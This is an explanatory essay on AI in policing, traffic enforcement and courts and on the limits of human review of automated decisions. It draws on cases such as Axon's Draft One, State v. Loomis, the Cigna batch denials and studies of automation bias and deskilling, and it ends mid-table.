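An error in a police report can influence decisions long after the incident. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official account of what happened. Judges use it when deciding whether to detain someone before trial, and lawyers rely on it in plea bargaining. If the defendant pleads guilty, nobody cross-examines the officer about the report.

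In a memo dated 25 September 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police they would refuse any report narrative written with AI. The memo, which appears in full in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The officer who signs such a report certifies it under penalty of perjury. If a defence lawyer exposes the mistake, the officer may blame the software but have no saved draft to prove it. Prosecutors may then have to tell defence lawyers in later cases about the officer's credibility problem.

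Other prosecutors have been less strict. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, urged police departments to be cautious, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Police in Warren, Michigan, began a 60-day pilot in August 2026. They argue that the report is still the officer's own because she must attest to it, although she has to write only 10% of the narrative herself.

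Axon also plants errors in its drafts for officers to find and delete. One states that the main suspect had an alibi "involving a time loop". This should catch an officer who signs without reading, but an absurd sentence is much easier to notice than a plausible one that reverses what a witness said. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns that officers may check less carefully after dozens of good drafts, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026).

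The digital rights group EFF found that in Draft One's original design, the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, which made such a change hard to detect. California addressed this in a law that Governor Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. Fresno's police were already using Draft One, according to KVPR (2025).

*California SB 524*, reproduced in AGORA, requires a police report written with AI to name the program used and state that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer must sign to verify the facts. The police must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement.

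A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the signed report and see what the officer changed. An auditor could do the same for a whole department and check drafts that officers signed unchanged against the footage, though the law doesn't require anyone to make these comparisons.

### Speed and red-light cameras

Traffic cameras were helping to issue fines decades before police used language models. An officer who stops a speeding driver can hear her explanation and let her off with a warning, but a camera can only record a car speeding or running a red light and photograph its number plate. Legislators therefore had to accept the camera's record as evidence and, in many places, make the owner liable for the fine regardless of who was driving.

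The Netherlands went especially far, reaching roughly stage 4. A law that took full effect in the early 1990s made administrative fines the penalty for most minor traffic offences, and a central agency now issues millions of them a year, largely by computer. Vehicle owners must pay unless they file an objection with the public prosecutor, and they can then appeal to a court. Many American cities remain at stage 2, because an officer or technician has to approve each citation.

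Police justify speed cameras on safety grounds. Wilson and colleagues (2010) reviewed 28 studies that counted crashes, and all found fewer crashes near cameras, with reductions of 8% to 49%. The quality of the studies varied, and some of the reduction may be chance. If a road averages six crashes a year and gets a camera after an unusual year with ten, crashes will probably fall even if the camera does nothing. Tang (2017) compared British sites before and after installation and still found 17–39% fewer accidents close to cameras, but also found signs of more accidents further away, where drivers may speed up again. Cameras also avoid roadside stops, which occasionally turn violent.

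The evidence for red-light cameras is more mixed, because some drivers brake sharply to avoid a fine. A US government study in 2005 found 25% fewer side-on collisions at junctions with cameras but 15% more rear-end ones. Side-on collisions are usually more dangerous, so the cameras still had a modest overall benefit. But Houston voters removed their city's cameras in a 2010 referendum, and Gallagher and Fisher (2020) found no evidence that the cameras had reduced total accidents or injuries there.

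Wrongful fines can accumulate quickly. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun found that a speed camera had recorded a car stopped at a red light as doing 38 miles per hour. A consultant's audit, which the city at first kept secret, estimated that more than 10% of citations were wrong, although state law required a police officer to review and sign each one. Baltimore was issuing roughly 700,000 citations a year at $40 each, so about 70,000 fines a year, worth $2.8 million, may have been wrong. The contractor earned a share of each paid fine, which gave it little reason to look for errors. The city switched its cameras off in 2013 and started a new programme in 2017.

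Police also use newer cameras to detect what drivers are doing. In the Netherlands, police software picks out photographs of people who seem to be holding a phone, and an officer checks each one. In 2023 a driver named Tim Hansen was fined €380, although he said he had only been scratching his head. Engineers can test a speed camera against a known speed, but someone has to interpret a photograph to decide whether a blurred hand is holding a phone. The officer who checked Hansen's photograph had apparently interpreted it the same way as the software.

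## Courts: from research help to draft judgments

A driver who contests a camera fine, or a suspect whom the police found through a software alert, may end up before a judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) describes a court's final decision as a citizen's last chance to assert her rights, including against a government office that used AI to decide her case. Most courts that use AI keep it out of that decision and use it to transcribe hearings, find precedents and summarise files. Some courts also use it to score defendants or draft judgments.

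### Transcripts, research and summaries

Judges in England and Wales have started with low-risk tasks. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, they have tested AI for transcribing and summarising material, blacking out confidential details, building chronologies and simplifying the language of documents. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group under the lead judge for AI assesses each new product or use.

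These tools are at stage 1, where the system only informs. Even so, a chronology leaves more room for bias than a transcript, which anyone can check against the recording. Building a chronology of a failed construction project means deciding which of 4,000 emails matter, and that choice can favour one side.

Some American judges have openly asked chatbots what words mean or what most people know. According to the University of Chicago, a federal appeals judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't determine the outcome. In 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., dissenting in a case about a dog left in a hot car, asked ChatGPT about the danger to show that it was common knowledge, and its answer supported his view. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the judge's own objection that the chatbot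 can also supply facts most people don't know, such as the 41st element in the periodic table. His three law clerks ran the same query and got slightly different answers, all beginning with "Yes".

Scher (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight federal appeals cases, and it disagreed with the court half the time about whether a legal text was ambiguous. A coin toss would do as well on average, but eight is a small sample and the model dates from 2023. Scher also argues that consulting a chatbot may break the rule against *ex parte* communication, or discussing a case with a judge when the other side can't hear or answer. Judges may look up a word in a dictionary without telling anyone, so the argument depends largely on whether a chatbot is more like a dictionary or an outside adviser. A dictionary gives the judge and both parties the same definition, which a chatbot may not.

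The University of Chicago reports that surveys suggest most federal judges now use AI in some form. Lawfare calls their options unsatisfactory. They can avoid the most advanced models, experiment through personal accounts, or rely on the AI that comes with their legal research software. A court can therefore get AI by renewing its research software subscription, much as the parking office got automatic fines.

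### Risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

A risk score is a prediction about the person a judge is about to sentence. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, the commercial risk score, which rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

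Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could check the information that went into the score but not how the software weighed it. He also objected that the score described a group, not him as an individual. If 70 of every 100 people with similar records reoffend, the score can't show whether Loomis is one of the 70.

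The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, holding that a trial court's use of a risk score doesn't violate due process (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022). But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

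These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could test that. A judge wavering between four years and six may not know what made her choose one over the other. The warnings also include no guidance on how far to discount a score that may be too high.

### Drafting judgments in England, America and China

Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful", according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). He took full responsibility for the text and said he could tell whether it was acceptable because he already knew the answer. Few judges already know the answer in every case, and those working in an unfamiliar area of law are less able to check a draft even though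 they have more use for one.

Courts have already issued faulty orders drafted with the help of AI. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders with serious errors and explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI in drafting them. In India, a trial court cited judgments that AI had invented. The country's Supreme Court warned in February 2026 that a decision based on fake judgments would amount to misconduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*.

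Chinese courts have gone further in using AI for judicial work. Their software finds similar past cases and, according to Chen and colleagues, helps judges by formulating judgments based on them. Some courts also use software that compares a judge's draft sentence with those in similar cases and warns the judge, and sometimes her superiors, if the sentence is unusual. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a large language model that can draft judgments. Formally, all these uses are at stage 1 or 2, because the Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI must not replace judges and that its output is only for reference.

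Despite that declaration, a warning that reaches a judge's superiors can shift real authority to the software, because she may expect more blame for departing from the usual sentence than for imposing it. Such warnings could also expose corruption, since a judge who takes bribes will probably impose some unusual sentences. Vos wonders how closely judges will check a machine's advice as they grow more confident in it.

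### Estonia's "robot judge" and automatic payment orders

In a February 2022 statement titled "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", Estonia's justice ministry said there had never been such a project, or even an ambition to start one. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, for example in payment orders, which let creditors collect debts that nobody disputes. People often cite Estonia as the first country to let AI decide court cases because of a 2019 WIRED article, which reported that the government was designing a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. Chen and colleagues repeated the story later in 2022, after the ministry had denied it.

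Germany already automates payment orders on a large scale. A creditor files a claim, and a court computer checks the form and issues an order, which carries the court's seal but needs no signature. The court doesn't examine whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, and if she does, the dispute can go to a judge. Otherwise the creditor can apply to have the debt enforced. This is roughly stage 4, and it requires no AI. It works because most people who receive an order don't contest it, but someone in hospital when the letter arrives can lose without a judge hearing her side.

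Private companies let machines settle contested cases. Vos cites a figure of 60 million eBay disputes a year, 90% of which end without human intervention. A buyer who dislikes the result can still go to court, though few people would do so over a £20 purchase.

### Testing models against federal judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges, giving AI models the same material to see how they would decide a contested case. The case was a war crimes appeal, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). In its four versions, the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from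 it.

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent seemed to have little effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathy, much as law students in the same experiment had. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which someone gives a friend a lift and crashes, and the court has to decide which state's law applies to the injured passenger's claim. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. GPT-5 got the legally correct answer every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the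 AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The 61 federal judges in the comparison made some errors, even when they had a firm rule to follow.

Only about eight judges saw each version of either case, so the size of the differences is uncertain. GPT-5's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model was answering variations on one problem. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Both experiments tested legal questions on written materials, but a trial judge spends much of her time deciding which witnesses to believe.

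In an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago, Posner suggested that the models are strict because they learn from published opinions, which present each decision as following from the law regardless of what influenced the judge. A model that learns only from these official explanations may apply them more faithfully than the judges who wrote them.

### When consistency helps and when it harms

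If a judge's sympathy depends on a defendant's accent or looks, a model that ignores both is fairer. Two people who did the same thing get the same result, and lawyers can tell clients what to expect, which makes cases easier to settle.

But Posner and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that judges can depart from rules that "would produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint". Suppose a tenant must file a defence within 14 days or lose her home, and she files on day 15 because she was in hospital. If the rule has no exceptions, a model that applies it strictly will order her eviction. A human judge might accept the defence anyway. But other judges might refuse, or bend the rule only for people they like.

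Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided almost exactly like the students, and few people think students make better judges. This argument isn't conclusive, because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a liar and still be too easily swayed by sympathy.

Consistency is more valuable in some areas of law than in others. Two judges calculating the interest on the same debt should reach the same figure. In sentencing, some variation is intended, because legislatures can't foresee every case and often give judges a range. Disagreement also helps the law develop, because an appeal court that sees two answers can compare the reasons for each. If every lower court used the same model, the appeal court might never see the second answer. Posner said he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue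 about it" in close cases.

### Whether people would accept a machine judge

Chen and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans to read short descriptions of cases and rate how fair the procedure was. In two experiments, they varied whether a person or an AI decided, whether the case concerned bail, a sentence or a consumer dispute, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. Participants rated human judges as fairer overall. But a hearing improved the ratings of both, and an AI that offered one could be rated as fair as a human judge who didn't. Making the AI's decision easier to understand also narrowed the gap.

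Participants seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they expected them to understand the litigant's position or give her a voice. If that is right, the gap could close once courts publish error rates showing that a machine does better. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and the experiments predate ChatGPT's release. Participants also read about a stranger's case, which is very different from losing one's own.

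A court could misuse these findings by offering machine-led hearings that make people feel fairly treated, even if nothing they say can change the result. The fairness ratings might then rise without the decisions getting any better.

Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that people will accept adverse decisions from a machine as readily as from a person, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He would let AI help judges work through the documents in a complex fraud case but never replace them. He thinks judges need empathy, and that their impressions and moral and emotional responses are an important part of judging. The war crimes experiment suggests he is right about how judges decide, but it doesn't show that their emotional responses improve their decisions. Chen and colleagues' participants also cared more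 about accuracy than he might expect.

### Consent and the right to a fair trial

Vos expects people to accept machine decisions in small disputes because the decisions will be quicker and cheaper. He suggests courts might begin with cases that mostly involve calculation, such as assessing damages for an injury or valuing a minority shareholder's stake. But he would allow this only if the parties gave free and fully informed consent. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees everyone a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

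A model may have biases from its training that neither side can detect, even though it might seem more impartial than a person because it has no money at stake and no friends in the courtroom. Independence is harder to secure. Suppose the justice ministry supplies the courts' model and is also the defendant in a prisoner's claim. The ministry can't dismiss a human judge for ruling against it, but it could replace the model with a new version. Parliament could reduce this danger by putting the courts in charge of the model.

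Lord Sales of the Supreme Court has suggested two ways to reconcile AI decisions with Article 6, according to Hilborne. One relies on consent, because people can already waive some fair-trial rights if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed. The other would let AI make the first decision in specialised fields such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. He regards serious criminal cases as very different.

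The European Court of Human Rights has accepted a similar arrangement with human officials. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), it found that a planning inspector was not independent enough of the government, but that the High Court's power to review his decision made up for this. The High Court could correct legal errors but not retry the facts. If a welfare model wrongly concluded that a claimant could walk 200 metres, a court with such limited powers might have to let that finding stand. Sales's proposal would protect her much better if the human court could re-examine her medical evidence, but that would reduce the savings.

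Requiring consent also causes problems in practice. A builder who is owed £3,000 might prefer a machine's decision this afternoon to a hearing in a year, but the customer who owes the money gains from the delay and can refuse. The need for both sides to agree has already held back the AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Consent also becomes less free as courts get slower. A government could let the queue for human judges grow and then cite the number of people choosing the machine as proof of its popularity. In his April lecture, Vos predicted that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much time and money they could save. That would make it hard to meet his condition that they fully understand what they are giving up.

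### What courts allowed in 2026

On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published limits on its own use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the approach as "cautious but positive". Legal Cheek reports that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" and that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use. This appears to rule out machine decisions even when both parties consent. But the judiciary can revise the policy as the technology develops, and Birss, who issued it, is about to succeed Vos as the most senior civil judge.

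Courts elsewhere have adopted similar rules. In February 2026, the Philippine Supreme Court approved a framework under which AI should not replace judicial decision-making (Daily Tribune, *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary*, 2026). Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September, months after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist (Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*). India's Gujarat High Court had adopted its own policy in April. The table compares three sets of rules.

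| Courts | What judges may use AI for | What AI may not do |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Approved tools for tasks such as transcripts, summaries and chronologies | Determine the outcome, or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion |
| Quebec | Correcting, rephrasing or translating the judge's own text; finding information in specified sources | Assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the reasons |
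| Gujarat | Finding precedents, transcribing, translating, and improving the language of drafts | Draft judgments or orders, weigh evidence, or take part in bail or sentencing decisions |

Quebec's guidelines and the English rules differ mainly on drafting. Quebec's would probably prohibit a judge from using ChatGPT to write part of his reasons, as Birss did in 2023. The English rules seem to allow AI drafting if the judge uses an approved tool, does the reasoning himself and checks the text.

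American appeals judges have also warned against relying too heavily on AI. After a Texas federal judge told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI in his work on an election case, an appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)). The Texas judge volunteered this information, but a judge who privately pastes a case file into a chatbot may never be found out, and Vos thinks it quite possible that some will be tempted to go beyond their guidance.

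### *Phillips v. Parlade*

In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. American judges are immune from such lawsuits even if they act maliciously, unless the act wasn't a judicial one or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. The litigant argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made without human thought can't be a judicial act and a judge who delegates all her decision-making acts without jurisdiction.

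The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case in August 2026. *Reason* quotes her explanation that an act is judicial if, among other things, it is a normal judicial function and concerns a case before the judge. Issuing a ruling passes that test, and the litigant had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro looked at the type of act, whereas the majority in the Australian case *Pintarich* asked whether an official had reached a conclusion. If a court applied the *Pintarich* test to a judge, an order the judge had never thought about might not count as a decision.

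Navarro didn't need to decide whether the state judge had used AI, because immunity would defeat the lawsuit even if the allegation were true. She also didn't decide whether a judge may lawfully rely on AI completely, or whether the resulting order is valid. Law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Reason that the litigant could still raise these objections in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Other federal judges don't have to follow Navarro's ruling.

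An appeal might not help him. Appeal courts mainly examine whether a ruling was legally sound, so an order written by a chatbot could stand if it contained no mistakes. He would also need evidence of how the judge had produced it. California makes police keep the first AI draft of a report, but litigants normally have no right to see a judge's drafts.

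## How well human review works as volume grows

Courts, police forces and agencies that let AI draft decisions usually promise that a person will check the result. In his Sydney lecture, Vos predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them without checking them carefully, under pressure of time and money.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each draft needs 500 hours, and if she catches 80% of the errors, 10 remain. If she spends three minutes on each draft, she needs only 50 hours, but if she then catches 20% of the errors, 40 remain.

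The careful review takes 450 more hours and catches 30 more errors, or one every 15 hours. If the reviewer's time costs £40 an hour, each extra correction costs £600. That is too much to spend on a £60 parking fine, but cheap if the error would make a family lose its home.

Now suppose the number of drafts rises to 10,000 and she has 500 hours a year to review them, or three minutes for each. The machine's error rate is still 5%, so it gets 500 drafts wrong. She misses 400 of those, 40 times as many as when she had 1,000 drafts to check. For her three-minute review to leave only 10 errors per 1,000 drafts, the machine's error rate would have to fall to 1.25%.

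The catch rates of 80% and 20% are assumptions. Actual rates depend on why reviewers miss errors, and giving them more time doesn't fix every cause.

### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna did this. For each test or treatment, software checked whether the patient's condition was on a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted it. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

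That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000. According to former employees, the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. The software used simple rule matching, which is much older than today's AI. The case is still good evidence about human review, because the law required a doctor's judgement and the company had arranged the work to leave almost no time for it.

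Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to check for one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. According to ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited figures in a letter to Cigna showing that about 80% of certain other denials, for treatment that needed advance approval, were overturned. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the batch denials.

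Experiments suggest that time pressure also changes how people use a machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people who assess tissue samples with the help of AI. Time pressure moved their answers closer to the AI's wrong ones, but it didn't make the AI's mistakes mislead them more often, possibly because the pressure was simulated.

### Automation bias among experts

Reviewers with plenty of time can still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

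| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's health depended on the answers.

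Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three others gave experts a realistic version of their own work and found a much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts doing realistic work. Still, an expert in an experiment is usually fresh and knows that researchers will look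 at her answers, so an official on her 600th file of the day may behave more like the online workers.

Some reviewers do very well with AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload also fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, so the radiologists don't seem to have missed more cancers despite doing less reading.

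Sánchez suggests that this works because the AI points to a spot on the image, which a radiologist can quickly inspect. An open-ended diagnosis is harder to check. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good advice because they couldn't tell that it was good. Checking a draft judgment is more like checking a diagnosis than a mark on an X-ray, because doing it properly means working through the evidence and the law again.

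### What reviewers can't see

Reviewers can miss an error because they never see the evidence of it. An officer working from photographs can't see a disabled-parking permit outside the frame, and Cigna's doctors weren't looking at medical records. More time with the same incomplete files wouldn't help them catch these errors.

Machines can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But many offices check only the cases that software flags, so a case it misses may get no human review.

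Human reviewers can't detect some faults by looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time couldn't calculate those rates. To find such faults, someone has to look at the results for thousands of people together, and a rule that requires a human signature on each case doesn't give anyone that job.

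### The cost of disagreeing

An official who expects more blame for overriding a machine than for agreeing with it may sign a decision she thinks is wrong. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable either for a misdiagnosis that results from following bad AI advice or for ignoring good advice. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, so courts may soon clarify what they expect of doctors.

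Rejecting an AI system's suggestion can also take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An office can accidentally create the same problem if approval takes one click and rejection requires a form.

Managers can make human review worse by measuring speed. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these claims each had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow, and the scorecard wouldn't have shown the wrong denials she prevented.

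### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence of it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after.

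The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have caused the whole drop. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other changes over those six months, such as a difference in why patients came. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was almost the same in both periods.

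*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use, and measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and was 36.3% after, though the adjusted figures show no clear change from the initial rate.

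The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks, and that habit could fade once the AI is gone. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, which suggests they weren't relying on it much. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest loss.

Neither study lasted long enough to test what happens when people stop doing a task for years. Endoscopists still handle the camera themselves at every examination, whereas an official who only approves drafts no longer does the original work.

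### Training people to check work they no longer do

New staff may never acquire the skill. According to Hilborne, Lord Sales told a legal conference in November 2026 that junior lawyers learn from the routine work that AI is taking over. They read 50 cases and come to see which matter, or write a bad argument and find out why it is bad. If machines do this work, courts could end up requiring a person to check every AI judgment while removing the training that person needs.

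Sales suggests that parts of legal education and professional training may need to exclude AI, so that people research, draft and reason for themselves. Firms and courts might also choose a smaller group of lawyers and judges and invest much more in each.

The training seems sensible, though a firm that pays for it could lose its best reviewers to a competitor that doesn't. The smaller group is harder to justify, because each expert would have more to review. If AI lets a court handle 10 times as many cases while the number of experts halves, each expert has 20 times as many drafts to check. A small group could keep up only if it examined only a fraction of the cases closely.

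### When judges depart from the score

People don't always defer to machines. Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for certain felonies, and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Defendants with high scores received longer sentences than they otherwise would have, and those with low scores received shorter ones. But judges often departed from the scores and seemed to use them less over time.

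Whether these departures improved the sentences depends on what sentences are for. Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and this leniency partly explains why. If the only goal is to prevent crime, the judges made the scores less useful. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing, and the scores did not account for this.

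Bail decisions offer a clearer test because judges making them are mainly supposed to predict behaviour. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. A court that could identify those judges would have a strong reason to have them do the reviews.

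Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to make pretrial decisions with and without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A reviewer who rejects 15% of drafts may therefore be correcting errors or introducing new ones.

### When oversight protects the system

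Ben Green, one of the researchers behind that experiment, later examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. Suppose a welfare office wants software that wrongly refuses 5% of claimants. Legislators might reject the software if it acted alone, but accept it if an officer must approve each refusal. If the officer catches only a fifth of the errors, the office will still wrongly refuse 4% of claimants.

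Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan. The EU's duty to make oversight possible requires less.

Weak review may still be better than none. In the opening example, the three-minute review corrects ten errors, with five hours of review for each. Under Green's argument, an office can keep that review, but nobody should approve a risky system because of it, since it catches so little.

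The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame even if that person had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given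 her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people do that kind of job badly.

An officer with three minutes per file is in a similar position. If one of the 40 errors she missed ruins somebody, the file has her signature on it, not that of the manager who set her workload. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that the more decisions machines propose, the harder it becomes to trace who is really responsible, even though the reviewer remains formally responsible. Their model is purely theoretical and uses no data.

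### Designs for better review

An office that can't spend 30 minutes on every draft has other options. The table compares several of them for the same 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, assuming that a blind decision takes an hour and that careful reviewers catch 80% of errors.

| Design | Hours | Errors corrected | What the office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
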